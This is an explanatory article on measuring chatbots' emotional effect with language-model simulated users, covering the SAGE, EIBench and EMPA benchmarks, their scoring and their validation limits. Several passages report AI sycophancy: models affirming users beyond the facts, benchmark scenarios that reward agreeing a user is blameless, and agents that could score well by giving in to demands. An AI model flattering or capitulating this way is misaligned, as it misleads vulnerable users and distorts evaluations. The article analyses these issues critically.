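# Simulated users as a measure of a conversational agent's emotional effect

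## What an emotional effect is and why simulated users are asked about it

A simulated user is a language model that plays a person talking to a chatbot. Developers of chatbots meant to comfort people use simulated users to estimate how a conversation would leave a real person feeling. The simulated user starts out upset and talks with the chatbot for several turns. During the conversation, it outputs an emotion score, a number usually from 0 to 100 that represents its character's emotional state. Real conversations of this kind are common. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 33% of 2,028 UK adults surveyed had used AI in the past year for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, mostly through general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.

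It is less obvious what the number should estimate. Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot late on a Sunday that she has quarrelled with her sister and cannot sleep. The chatbot answers that a fight with someone close is painful, and suggests she write down what she wants to say in the morning and leave it for tonight. She replies, "thanks, that helps."

Her three words could fit several possibilities. She may only be being polite. Kirk and colleagues cite an old finding that people are polite to computers, and thanking someone is also a normal way to end a conversation. She may mean it and feel better for an hour, until she is lying awake again. Or the note may lead to a phone call on Monday, the sisters may make up, and the next few weeks may go better than they otherwise would have.

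Researchers therefore have to choose which level to measure. *Expressed emotion* is what an observer reads in her words, here gratitude and perhaps relief. *Felt emotion* is the emotion she has, which researchers usually learn by asking her. *Momentary mood* is how she feels overall right now. She can be relieved about the advice and still be in a low mood. Researchers typically have people rate their mood just before and just after a conversation. *Wellbeing* is how her life and mental health are going over weeks or longer, and measuring it requires validated questionnaires.

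These levels differ more than one might expect. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 social media users in the United States submit 729 of their own posts and label each with any of 27 emotions, or as neutral. Six other people and five language models then labelled the same posts. Their agreement with the writers' own labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. The models did better than the human readers on most emotions, but both did badly on relief, which is much of what a comforting chatbot is supposed to produce. The models were of the GPT-4o generation, and newer ones may read posts better, though no reader can recover what the writer left out. Agreement with what the writers felt could be even lower, because they labelled the emotions they believed their posts expressed,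 which may not be everything they felt.

Seeing the woman's face would not be enough to tell how she felt either. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* cites a meta-analysis in which facial expressions agreed only modestly or weakly with the emotions people reported. According to *Expression Authenticity*, people can display emotions they do not feel, and observers are poor at telling the difference.

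A chatbot can also improve people's mood without improving their wellbeing. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warmer chatbot left people in a better mood after each conversation than a colder one did, but had no discernible benefit to their psychosocial health at the end. Longer-term benefits are possible. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a campus trial of a chatbot programme that encouraged real-world actions such as expressing gratitude, in which the treated group reported more positive affect than the control group at weeks four and six. Still, a mood rating cannot be used as a wellbeing rating without further evidence.

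### When an effect counts as genuine

People who ask whether a chatbot's comfort is "genuine" may mean any of three things. They may want to know whether the woman really feels better or just typed something polite. They may want to know whether the comfort will leave her better off next week, in her own judgment. Or they may suspect that the chatbot comforted her by flattery, and want to know whether she would have felt better without it.

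The worry about flattery is about sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering someone beyond what the facts or their interests support. If the chatbot had told the woman that her sister was entirely in the wrong, she might have felt even better on Sunday night but been less inclined to call on Monday. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. The 11 leading models they tested affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, and a single interaction with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. Yet people do feel comforted by sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), most participants who could choose among response styles preferred the sycophantic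 one because it made them feel most understood.

So an effect can be genuine in one sense and not in another. For example, honest comfort may wear off by morning, and flattery may cheer someone up for a long time. Each sense also requires different evidence. Asking the woman how she feels helps show whether she feels better. Finding out whether the improvement lasts requires a follow-up weeks later, preferably with a comparison group, because people often make up after a quarrel without a chatbot's help. To detect flattery, someone has to examine what the chatbot wrote, preferably someone who knows what to look for. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a majority vote of lay evaluators caught only 60% of the expert-confirmed instances of a model endorsing the user's view of things. The person who received the comfort is probably not in a much better position to notice.

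### Agent, simulated user and judge

A simulated test involves three roles. The *agent* is the conversational system whose emotional effect the developer wants to measure. The *simulated user* is the language model that plays the person. The *judge* is the language model that rates the conversation, and it can be the same model as the simulated user. In the SAGE framework from *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), for example, one model writes the user's messages and updates the emotion score at every turn.

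To run the Sunday-night conversation as a test, a developer would give the simulated user a low starting emotion score and a description of the woman, the quarrel and what she hopes to get out of talking about it. If the agent replied as above, the simulated user might also write "thanks, that helps", and its score might go from 30 to 45. Both the thanks and the 45 are generated text, and there is no real person to ask whether the thanks were sincere or how things turned out. Whether language models have feelings is a separate question, because the developer wants to know about the feelings of people like the woman. The score is at most a prediction of what a person would have felt.

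Developers use simulated users to predict people's reactions partly because asking people is expensive and slow. Kirk and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour, and about 2,000 people in their main trial each held 20 conversations of five to ten minutes. The conversations alone would have cost roughly £40,000 to £80,000, before questionnaires and bonuses, and the trial tested only five settings of a single underlying model. Their experiments ran from early April to late June 2025. A developer who revises an agent every week cannot wait that long, whereas a few hundred simulated conversations can finish within a day.

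Simulation also makes it possible to repeat a situation. A person cannot have the same bad night twice, and the people who try one agent differ from the people who try another. A simulated user can describe the same quarrel to every agent, starting with the same message. *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025) used a simulated distressed client to get controlled, repeatable scenarios, although the supporters in that study were people. The repetition is imperfect because language models usually sample their replies with some randomness, so the conversations diverge after the opening.

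The best reason to use simulated users may be ethical. Someone in distress should not be the first to find out that a new agent responds badly to distress, and a developer can discard an agent that does badly with simulated users before any vulnerable person uses it. Kirk and colleagues needed ethics approval, informed consent, continuous monitoring, weekly debriefs and a button in every conversation for reporting harm, even though their sample came from the general population. A trial with people in crisis would need more safeguards.

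None of this makes the prediction accurate. Zhang and colleagues, who designed the simulation, describe real users' emotional responses as the most authentic feedback on an agent, so by their own account the simulation is a substitute. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* that researchers now widely use simulated users, both to produce the user's side of a conversation and to evaluate the agent, and often assume without rigorous checks that these simulations behave like real people.

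### Reliability, validity and correlation

Psychologists have long had to check whether a score tracks a state of mind, and their terms apply here. For example, the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, asks patients to rate how often they have had each of nine symptoms over the last two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total between 0 and 27. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, tested it on 6,000 patients in American clinics.

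*Reliability* is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it. Mental health professionals telephoned 580 of the patients within 48 hours and went through the nine symptoms again. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.84, with nearly identical averages (5.08 and 5.03). Reliability is necessary but easy to achieve, since a simulated user that gave every agent a 70 would be perfectly consistent but useless for comparing them.

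*Criterion validity* is the degree to which a score agrees with an accepted outside measure. For the PHQ-9, that measure was a structured interview by a professional who had not seen the score. Of the 41 patients whom the interviewers diagnosed with major depression, 36 had scored 10 or more, and 88% of the patients without that diagnosis had scored below 10. For an emotion score, the natural criterion is what people themselves report after talking to the same agents.

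*Construct validity* is how well a score measures the thing it is named after. No single comparison can establish this, so researchers check whether the score correlates more with the things it should track than with the things it shouldn't. Kroenke and colleagues found that patients with higher PHQ-9 scores functioned worse in daily life, and that the correlation was strongest for mental health (0.73) and weakest for bodily pain (0.33). If it had been strongest for pain, one would suspect that the questionnaire measured general ill health. One might similarly suspect that an emotion score measures how warm or agreeable the agent's text is, regardless of how that text would affect a person.

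Much of the evidence consists of correlations. The *Pearson correlation* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. A *rank correlation* compares only their order. Suppose four agents get emotion scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 from simulated users, and average ratings of 50, 52, 54 and 80 from people. Both sets put the agents in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1, but the Pearson correlation is about 0.84.

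If the human ratings were instead 61, 62, 63 and 64, both correlations would be exactly 1, even though an improvement of twenty points with simulated users would correspond to a single point with people. A high correlation can therefore support a choice between agents without showing how much good either one does. The same distinction matters when a developer replaces one simulated user or judge with another. The swap is *order-preserving* if the ranking of the agents stays the same, and *scale-stable* if the size of the scores stays the same.

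### What researchers ask people

Momentary mood takes only seconds to record. Betella and Verschure (2016), in *The Affective Slider*, designed two on-screen sliders, one for pleasure and one for arousal (how calm or worked up the person is). They checked the sliders against an older picture-based scale by having people rate a series of images with both. The affect grid, which Kirk and colleagues used before and after emotional conversations, collects the same two ratings with a single mark on a square. The version in *The impact of binaural beats on creativity* has nine steps each way. Of all the human instruments, a mood slider looks most like an emotion score, so it is the obvious one to compare with such a score.

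The WHO-5 measures general wellbeing with five positive statements, and WHO (2024) publishes it as an open-access form. The PHQ-9 measures depression. The related GAD-7, from Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues (2006) in *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, measures anxiety, and the UCLA Loneliness Scale measures loneliness.

| Instrument | Example of what the person rates | Period | Scoring |
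|---|---|---|---|
| Mood slider | Pleasure and arousal | Right now | One position per slider |
| WHO-5 | Feeling "cheerful and in good spirits" | Last two weeks | 0 to 100, higher is better |
| PHQ-9 | Symptoms of depression, such as low mood | Last two weeks | 0 to 27, higher is worse |
| GAD-7 | "Not being able to stop or control worrying" | Last two weeks | 0 to 21, higher is worse |
| UCLA scale | "I lack companionship" | None given | 1 (never) to 4 (often) per statement |

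Some of these questionnaires have clinical cut-offs. WHO suggests treating a WHO-5 score below 50 as a sign of poor mental wellbeing and a reason for further assessment, and Spitzer and colleagues recommend a cut-off of 10 on the GAD-7 for identifying probable cases of anxiety disorder. A score past the cut-off is a reason to look closer, but it isn't a diagnosis. In the PHQ-9 interviews, 103 of the 580 patients scored 10 or more, and only 36 of those had major depression.

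The two-week period limits what these questionnaires can detect. If the woman filled in a WHO-5 on Sunday night, right after her conversation, her answers would be almost entirely about the days before it. The states they measure also tend to change slowly: of the patients who scored 10 or more on the GAD-7, 96% had had symptoms for at least a month. Researchers looking for an effect on wellbeing have to measure it later, and a single conversation may well have too small an effect to detect then.

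Long questionnaires tire people, so trials often use short forms. Kirk and colleagues used four questions to measure depression and anxiety together, and eight to measure loneliness. *A Short Scale for Measuring Loneliness in Large Surveys*, by Hughes, Waite and colleagues (2004), presents a three-item loneliness scale for telephone surveys. It is often called the "UCLA 3-item scale" because it derives from the UCLA scale, but that is not its official name, as Britain's Office for National Statistics acknowledged in a 2025 correction to its *Recommended national indicators of loneliness* (2018).

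## How a simulated user's emotion is turned into a score

Researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent released the SAGE framework in 2025. In SAGE, a language model invents a character with a problem, plays that character and updates the character's emotion score after each of the agent's replies. The score at the end of the conversation is the agent's grade. Later designs divide this work differently or use several scores instead of one.

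### Inventing the character

Zhang and colleagues define a simulated user as S = ⟨p, b, g, h, M⟩, where p is a persona, b is a background story, g is a conversation goal, h is a hidden intention, and M is the language model that does the writing and reasoning. By default, M is DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024.

To vary the simulated users, a program randomly draws an age, three personality keywords and three sentences that the person might say to a friend. The model turns these into a profile with a name, a job, habits, hobbies and a way of speaking. For tests of emotional support, the pool of keywords includes traits such as anger, suspicion and anxiety.

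A second prompt instructs the model to write the character's background as a screenwriter would. The prompt supplies a theme, such as how to break up with a partner, and the model writes the cause of the trouble, a timeline with the character's thoughts at each point, and the solutions that have already failed. Before the conversation with the agent starts, the model also writes rules for which kinds of reply will raise the character's emotion and which will lower it.

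Every character has the same general goal, a heart-to-heart talk, but the hidden intention varies. The 100 scenarios use eight of them.

| What the character secretly wants | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Advice that can really solve the problem | 15 |
| Deep empathy, beyond simple comfort | 13 |
| Sincere praise for something specific they did | 13 |
| Guidance towards self-reflection and growth | 13 |
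| Someone to listen while they vent | 12 |
| An analysis that looks at the problem from several sides | 12 |
| An explanation of why other people acted as they did | 11 |
| Agreement that they did nothing wrong | 11 |

The character may hint at the intention but must not state it, so the agent has to infer it. The agent gets only a short prompt describing it as an emotionally intelligent conversation partner who makes users feel comfortable or happy, or gives them the help they need.

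The scoring in the 11 scenarios in the table's last row can reward sycophancy. The model raises the score when the agent agrees that the character is blameless, even if the background story doesn't support that. An agent that gently disagrees may help the character but will probably lose points.

### Two reasoning steps per turn

After each reply from the agent, the model runs twice. The first run updates the emotion score:

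⟨eₜ, thoughtsₜ⟩ = f_emo(S, cₜ₋₁, eₜ₋₁)

Here eₜ₋₁ is the score before the agent's latest reply, cₜ₋₁ is the conversation so far, including that reply, and eₜ is the new score. The function f_emo is a prompt, so it has no fixed coefficients. The model first answers a series of questions: what the agent is trying to convey, whether that fits the character's purpose and hidden intention, what is going through the character's mind, and how the character feels about the reply. The model then gives a number between −10 and +10, which the program adds to the old score, so a rise from 30 to 45 takes at least two replies.

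The second run writes the character's next message, aₜ:

⟨aₜ, planₜ⟩ = f_reply(S, cₜ₋₁, eₜ, thoughtsₜ)

The new score eₜ affects the conversation because it is one of the inputs. The program first assigns it to one of five bands, each with its own instructions.

| Emotion score | Instructions for the next message |
|---|---|
| 100 or more | Thank the agent, say goodbye and end the conversation |
| 70 to just under 100 | Respond fairly positively |
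| 40 to just under 70 | Feel neither positive nor negative |
| 10 to just under 40 | Respond fairly negatively |
| Below 10 | Say goodbye and end the conversation |

Within its band, the model chooses an attitude, an aim, a tone and some content, and keeps the message short.

Zhang and colleagues give no general value for the starting score, e₀, but their published example starts at 40, the bottom of the neutral band. From there, an agent needs at least six excellent replies to reach the ceiling, while four terrible ones take the score to the floor and end the conversation. The paper also doesn't specify a limit on the number of turns, though there must be one, since many conversations finish between the two thresholds. Anyone who wants to compare scores across studies should check the starting score and the turn limit in the code.

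The published example shows how the first step scores different styles of reply. A character who goes to many events says that something always seems to be missing, and four agents answer this same opening message. GPT-4o-Latest suggests that the character may be looking for a deeper connection and asks which piece is missing, and the score rises from 40 to 50. OpenAI's o3 lists four kinds of "gap", adds exercises for finding the missing piece, and gets 45. DeepSeek-R1 recommends paying attention to moments that make the character's eyes light up, and gets 35. Gemini 2.5 Pro compares the feeling to a missing link in its own data, and the score falls to 30. The character replies that the analogy sounds impressive, then asks whether the agent really understands what it is like to come home to an empty house.

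### A conversation, reply by reply

Suppose a developer uses SAGE to simulate the woman who quarrelled with her sister. Her hidden intention is to have someone listen while she vents, and her emotion score starts at 40. The numbers below are invented, but they follow SAGE's rules.

| Reply | What the agent does | Change | New score | What the woman writes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists four tips for falling asleep | −8 | 32 | One curt line: she has tried all that |
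| 2 | Apologises and asks what the quarrel was about | +6 | 38 | Her sister booked their mother's birthday dinner without asking her |
| 3 | Says that being left out must have hurt more than the choice of restaurant | +9 | 47 | A longer message about how her sister has decided everything since their father died |
| 4 | Suggests that her sister wanted to spare her the work | −5 | 42 | A polite "maybe" |
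| 5 | Asks what it was like to find out about the dinner | +10 | 52 | She felt like a guest in her own family |

If the turn limit falls here, the agent's grade for this scenario is 52.

The first reply lowers the score by more than eight points, into the negative band, so the woman's next message is curt and tells the agent little. She doesn't volunteer the family history that makes the fifth reply possible until after the third reply, when she is back in the neutral band. Two agents that start with the same message can therefore end up in very different conversations, and part of the gap between their scores comes from how difficult each made its own conversation.

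The fourth reply loses points because of the hidden intention. If the woman had secretly wanted to understand her sister's behavior, the same sentence would probably have gained points. That is partly reasonable, since people want different things from a conversation. But in real life the fourth reply might be the one she remembers on Monday, when she is deciding whether to call, and SAGE's score can't reflect that.

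### What the number stands for

SAGE's prompt describes the score as a mixture of emotion and participation that represents whether the character "enjoys and is engaged in the current dialogue". By this definition, the woman's score of 52 measures how she finds the conversation rather than her mood at that moment. SAGE scores and people's mood ratings therefore measure slightly different things, and a researcher comparing them might get closer agreement by asking people how they found the chat.

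The final score is the starting score plus all the changes, so it depends on how long the conversation lasts. An agent that gains 3 points per reply from a start of 40 will have 55 after five replies, 70 after ten and a perfect 100 after twenty. A developer who allows twenty turns will therefore report a much higher score than one who allows five, even though the agent's replies are equally good throughout.

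The grade also doesn't reflect how the score changed during the conversation. An agent that lowers a character's score to 15 and then raises it to 60 gets the same grade as one that raises it gradually from 40 to 60. For a user in crisis, the dip could be the most important part of the conversation. SAGE records every intermediate score and the simulated thoughts behind it, so a developer can look for the lowest point, but the leaderboard uses only the last score.

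SAGE also treats emotion as a single score that rises when a reply fits the character's one hidden wish and falls when it doesn't. Sadness, anger and boredom all lower this score, and a character never wants two incompatible things at once, though people often do after a quarrel.

### The 2025 leaderboard

Zhang and colleagues put 18 models through the 100 scenarios and averaged the final scores. The results ranged from 19.1 for Qwen2.5-72B to 79.9 for GPT-4o-Latest. These eight models show the spread:

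| Agent | Average final score | Conversations ending at the ceiling | Conversations ending at the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Latest (March 2025) | 79.9 | 51 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.2 | 35 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.9 | 34 | 25 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 62.7 | 23 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 54.4 | 19 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.7 | 31 | 28 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 31.8 | 7 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.1 | 4 | 70 |

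Results vary widely between models. About half of the characters ended the conversation in disgust when talking to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but only four did with the version from the following March. If every conversation opened at 40, as in the published example, seven of the 18 models lowered the characters' scores on average.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 Preview have nearly the same average score, but Gemini received both the maximum and the minimum score more often. I expect most developers building an agent for distressed people would prefer the model with fewer minimum scores, and they couldn't identify it from the average alone.

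Zhang and colleagues compare their ranking with Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between anonymous answers. Across the 18 models in their table, SAGE and Arena scores have a rank correlation of about 0.77. The two leaderboards therefore measure overlapping things, and the table does not fully support the paper's conclusion that social skill is independent of general helpfulness. The largest disagreements are over GPT-4.1 and the two versions of Claude 3.7, which all do much better on SAGE. These differences could reflect either social skill or the biases of DeepSeek-V3.

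These results are from 2025, and developers have since replaced the models tested. Zhang and colleagues published a version of the paper in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026, but it still covers 18 models and names the same leaders. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports newer scores for two small open models, using SAGE's default settings. Qwen3-8B scored 16.3 and Qwen3-32B scored 27.5, but these scores give little indication of how the best current models would do.

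### Separate scores for upset and trust

Zhu and colleagues ran SAGE to see whether models they had trained on their own benchmark, EIBench, also improved on a different test. EIBench replaces the single emotion score with two scores from 0 to 100, one for how upset the simulated user is and one for how far the user trusts the agent and is willing to engage with it. One score can improve without the other. For example, the woman might calm down because she has given up on getting any help from the chatbot.

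As in SAGE, the model that plays the user also assigns the changes, but Zhu and colleagues give it stricter rules. It has to pick a size category before a number. A generic acknowledgement is worth 1 or 2 points, a reply that addresses the user's actual concern 3 to 5, and one that shifts the user's stance 6 to 8. Changes of up to 10 are for rare events such as an explicit insult. Zhu and colleagues also instruct the model not to accept apologies too quickly, and to mark down long replies, lecturing and repeated strategies. Conversations last at most eight turns by default.

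The final numbers are not yet the grade. Each scenario comes with three *anchors* on each scale: where the user starts, where a realistic success would leave them, and where a clear failure would. Gemini 3.1 Pro proposes the anchors using descriptions of observable behaviour. For example, an upset score between 41 and 60 means that the user has a sharp or distant tone and pushes back. A second model then checks the anchors. For a final value x on either scale, the score is

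f(x) = (x − start) / (success − start), if x has moved towards success

f(x) = −(x − start) / (failure − start), if x has moved towards failure

with a maximum of +1 and a minimum of −1. The grade is the average of the two scores, and the leaderboard multiplies it by 100.

Suppose the woman's upset score starts at 70, with success at 35 and failure at 95, and her trust score starts at 45, with success at 75 and failure at 5. If she ends the conversation at 56 for upset and 54 for trust, she has moved 40% of the way to success on the first scale and 30% on the second, so the agent gets the average, +35. If she calms down by the same amount but her trust drops to 25, she has moved halfway to failure on the trust scale, which counts as −50, and the agent's average is −5. SAGE could easily have given both conversations the same score.

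Anchors make scenarios of different difficulty comparable, but they also determine how much each point of emotional change affects the score. In this example, the woman has to become 35 points calmer for the agent to score a full +1, but only 25 points more upset for it to score a full −1. Setting the anchors therefore requires judging how bad it is to make someone feel worse, and here most of that judgment comes from a language model.

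EIBench's 213 test scenarios fall into four types. In *support* scenes, something bad has happened to the user, such as losing a job after eight years. In *defence* scenes, the user puts pressure on the agent, for instance by demanding a refund after the deadline. In *repair* scenes, the agent has made a mistake, and in *charm* scenes, it has to get on with a stranger. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first among 15 models with an average of +23.0, and Qwen3-8B came last with −22.4. Scores differed just as much between types of scene. Claude scored +56.5 on support but −14.6 on defence, and all 15 models scored below zero on defence. A high score for comforting people therefore does not show that an agent can say no to them without making things worse.

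In one of the refund conversations, Qwen3-8B repeated the 14-day policy almost word for word at every turn. The customer finished at 91 for upset and 8 for trust, which gave the model a score of −0.81. A version that Zhu and colleagues had trained on the benchmark asked what had gone wrong, offered a credit, and scored +0.38.

The success anchors for defence scenes are deliberately modest, because a customer who doesn't get a refund will rarely leave happy. But the formula measures only the customer's state, not whether the agent kept to the policy, so an agent that simply gave in might score very well. Developers who use defence scenes to test for sycophancy would need a separate check on what the agent conceded.

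The "upset" scale also stands for different emotions in different scenes: anger in defence and repair, sadness or despair in support, and aversion or boredom in charm. But the simulated user's prompt uses the word "anger" for the scale throughout, and includes an instruction to be sharper, more clipped and more closed-off above 60. This behaviour suits an angry customer better than a grieving person, who may well become more talkative or tearful.

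### Unmet needs and a separate judge

In both SAGE and EIBench, the model that plays the user also decides how the user feels. *EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), from a different team than SAGE, gives that decision to a separate judge model, which rates the agent's replies. A third component, the director, can release more of the user's memories, change the pace or stop the conversation. The team argues that a single model doing all of this would tend to agree with itself and miss slow failures, such as an agent that keeps soothing someone without making progress.

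The judge tracks three unmet needs rather than a running emotion score: to be understood (the *cognitive* need), to have one's feelings shared and accepted (*affective*), and to feel affirmed and able to act (*proactive*). For example, one character, a 23-year-old who has quit her job to study for a postgraduate entrance exam, mainly needs someone to affirm her reasons for doing so. She has little need for study tips, and slogans about hard work irritate her.

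Before the conversation, the judge reads the character's description and rates nine indicators from 0 to 3, such as how intense her emotions are and how deeply she hides them. A fixed key converts the ratings into a vector P of three deficits, where zero on all three means she has no unmet needs. During the conversation, the judge rates the agent's recent replies for progress and harm on each of the three needs. A competent reply earns 1 point on a need, an exceptional one earns 3, and a harmful one loses 2 to 5. The resulting vector v updates the deficits.

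How much credit the agent gets depends on direction. The program computes

ΔE = v · (−P / ‖P‖)

which is the part of the agent's effort that points towards what the user needs most. Suppose the woman has deficits of 6 for being understood, 18 for having her feelings accepted and 9 for being affirmed, so P = (−6, −18, −9), with length 21. A reply that simply acknowledges how much the quarrel hurts earns +1 on the second need, and ΔE is 18/21, or about 0.86. A brilliant new perspective on the quarrel earns +3 on the first need, and ΔE is 3 × 6/21, which is also 0.86. Since she mainly wants her feelings accepted, the brilliant insight is worth no more than an ordinary kind remark.

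EMPA tested whether the score depends on the character. For 251 replies that suited a character's needs, the test reversed the character's priorities and left the replies unchanged. The score dropped in 72.5% of cases, by 1.22 on average. The median drop was only 0.17, so for many replies the change hardly affected the score.

They also replaced 98 replies with empty warmth, motivational slogans or psychological jargon. The score fell by 4.36 on average, whereas a score without the detailed criteria rose by 1.65. This is good evidence for splitting a judgment into parts. It is weaker evidence that the score tracks what people feel, because the judge's instructions require it to penalise showy empathy. These replies are closer to hollow comfort than to telling users they are right when they are wrong, although the team calls the replies sycophantic.

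A conversation counts as a success if its accumulated ΔE passes a minimum and it either brings the deficits close to zero or keeps the agent's efforts well aligned with the user's needs. The second condition allows for people whose distress no single conversation could resolve. The leaderboard index combines nine measures, weighted 40% for outcome, 20% for efficiency and 40% for stability. On 30 mostly difficult scenarios, Claude 4.6 Opus scored 107.2 and Qwen3-8B scored 12.2.

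Because the index combines nine measures, it can give a model points even when the model makes little progress. One measure is how direct a path the deficits take from start to finish, and a straight path in the wrong direction counts as direct. Qwen3-8B made almost no progress, yet it scored 85 out of 100 for directness, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. This measure supplied nearly half of Qwen3-8B's 12.2 points on the index.

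The larger assumption is that an outside judge can tell how a reply affected someone by reading the reply. The judge must quote the agent's words as evidence for every rating, but it doesn't need to cite any change in the user. If the woman wrote that she felt no better, her deficits could still shrink because the judge thought the reply should have helped. The minimum on accumulated ΔE has a similar effect, since the team introduced it partly to stop agents from succeeding through passive listening, which is what 12 of the 100 characters in SAGE want.

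## What the published validation of these scores shows

Zhang and colleagues checked SAGE's emotion score by correlating it with two other ratings of the same conversations and by asking four people whether changes in the score looked right. The abstract of the paper's 2026 version presents the correlations as "validating psychological fidelity". But neither check involved anyone who had talked to one of the agents about their own problem, so the score could not be compared with emotions a user had felt.

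### Two correlations from one model

The correlations cover ten agents, each tested on the same 100 scenarios. DeepSeek-V3 played the user, wrote the user's inner thoughts, and then gave both ratings that Zhang and colleagues compared with the emotion score.

One of these ratings uses the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about relationship quality used particularly in counselling. The short version has 12 statements, such as "I feel that the other person genuinely likes me". In SAGE, DeepSeek-V3 read the simulated user's inner thoughts from the whole conversation and rated its agreement with each statement as if it were the user. The result had a correlation of 0.82 with the final emotion score.

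Those thoughts are not an independent record of how the user felt, because the model writes them in the same step as the change in score. After a bad reply, DeepSeek-V3 might write that the woman who quarrelled with her sister feels brushed off, and then put down −8. When a second run reads that she feels brushed off, it will naturally disagree that the other person understands her. So the correlation mainly shows that the score is consistent with the thoughts the model wrote just before it. That consistency is worth checking, since a score that rose while the thoughts got gloomier would be broken.

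The questionnaire also asks about something other than mood. The woman could feel thoroughly understood and still be miserable.

For the other rating, DeepSeek-V3 saw the conversation without the thoughts. It rated 15 statements in three categories drawn up by Gemini 2.5 Pro: how natural the agent sounded, how attentive it was and how much connection the user felt. This rating correlated with the emotion score at 0.79. Hiding the thoughts makes the comparison somewhat more independent, but the score determines how positively the simulated user responds, so a judge can infer much of it from the user's tone. One of the 15 statements, "This interaction left me with a warm feeling", measures nearly the same thing as the score.

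Zhang and colleagues discuss both results agent by agent but do not say whether the correlations compare ten averages or about 1,000 individual conversations. If they compare ten averages, the 95% confidence interval around 0.82 runs from about 0.39 to 0.96. If they compare 1,000 conversations, it runs from about 0.80 to 0.84, or somewhat wider because many of the conversations share a scenario or an agent.

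Averages also tend to agree better than scores for single conversations. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares human raters with a panel of judge models on 300 samples of model behaviour. On single samples, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Averaging the samples for each of the 25 models raised the correlation for guardedness to 0.78. Averaging cancels random errors, but it would not remove a judge's bias toward one agent's style, which would affect all of that agent's conversations in the same direction.

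### How a shared habit produces a high correlation

Two ratings can agree because both measure the same thing, or because the same method produced them. Psychologists call the second *shared-method variance*. For instance, if someone circles high numbers on every questionnaire, their answers about unrelated subjects will look related.

Suppose two ratings, A and B, both depend partly on what a person would feel (F) and partly on a tendency of the model that gives the ratings (H). For example, the model might rate replies higher when they analyse the causes of a problem.

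A = 0.3F + 0.85H + noise

B = 0.3F + 0.85H + noise

All four quantities have a variance of 1, F and H are unrelated, and the noise in A is unrelated to the noise in B. The numbers 0.3 and 0.85 are called *loadings*. The correlation between the ratings is then

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.09 + 0.7225 ≈ 0.81

which is about what Zhang and colleagues found. Yet each rating correlates with the feeling at only 0.3, so the feeling accounts for 9% of the variation in either of them.

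Quite different loadings give almost the same correlation. The last column of this table adds people's own reports, assuming these reports load 0.9 on the feeling and the model's habit does not affect them.

| Loading on the feeling | Loading on the habit | Correlation between the two ratings | Correlation of each rating with people's reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
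| 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

SAGE would be nearly useless for predicting feelings if the top row were correct, and very good if the bottom row were. The published correlations are consistent with all three rows, and we would need reports from people to determine which is correct.

Nobody has measured how large this scoring habit is in SAGE, but there are signs of such habits. When Zhang and colleagues had other models play the user, they noticed in spot checks that GPT-4o gave high scores to surface-level reassurance, such as "Everything will be fine!", while DeepSeek-V3 gave low scores to generic comfort that didn't analyse causes. The two models' scores can't both accurately reflect how much the same reassurance would help the same person. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate output from its own model family, would be another such habit, and two of the ten agents were DeepSeek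 models.

Using a different model for the ratings would help, but only to the extent that the two models have different biases. If both had learned from similar text that comforting replies name the user's feelings, their ratings would still agree even if naming feelings didn't comfort people.

### What the four annotators checked

Zhang and colleagues also randomly sampled 100 dialogue contexts and gave four human annotators the same information the model had received. The annotators first decided whether the user's emotion score should go up or down. They then saw the model's answer, including the simulated inner thoughts, and decided whether it was reasonable.

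| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average agreement between the model and an annotator on up or down | 85.3% |
| Agreement between the model and the annotators' majority | 90.0% |
| Average agreement among annotators on up or down | 78.5% |
| Answers from the model that annotators found reasonable | 89.5% |
| Average agreement among annotators on what was reasonable | 83.3% |

The model agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other, which can happen if each reply has an obvious reading and every annotator occasionally departs from it. If they do so independently, agreement of 78.5% between annotators means that each gives the obvious reading about 88% of the time. A model that always gave it would then match a typical annotator 88% of the time, close to the model's actual 85.3%. If this explanation is right, DeepSeek-V3 is very good at predicting what an average observer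 would answer.

The figures are less impressive than they would be for a question with more possible answers, because random guessing between up and down gives 50% agreement. Chance agreement is higher if one answer is much more common. If the model and the annotators each answered "up" 80% of the time, they would agree on 68% of cases by chance. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the score rose.

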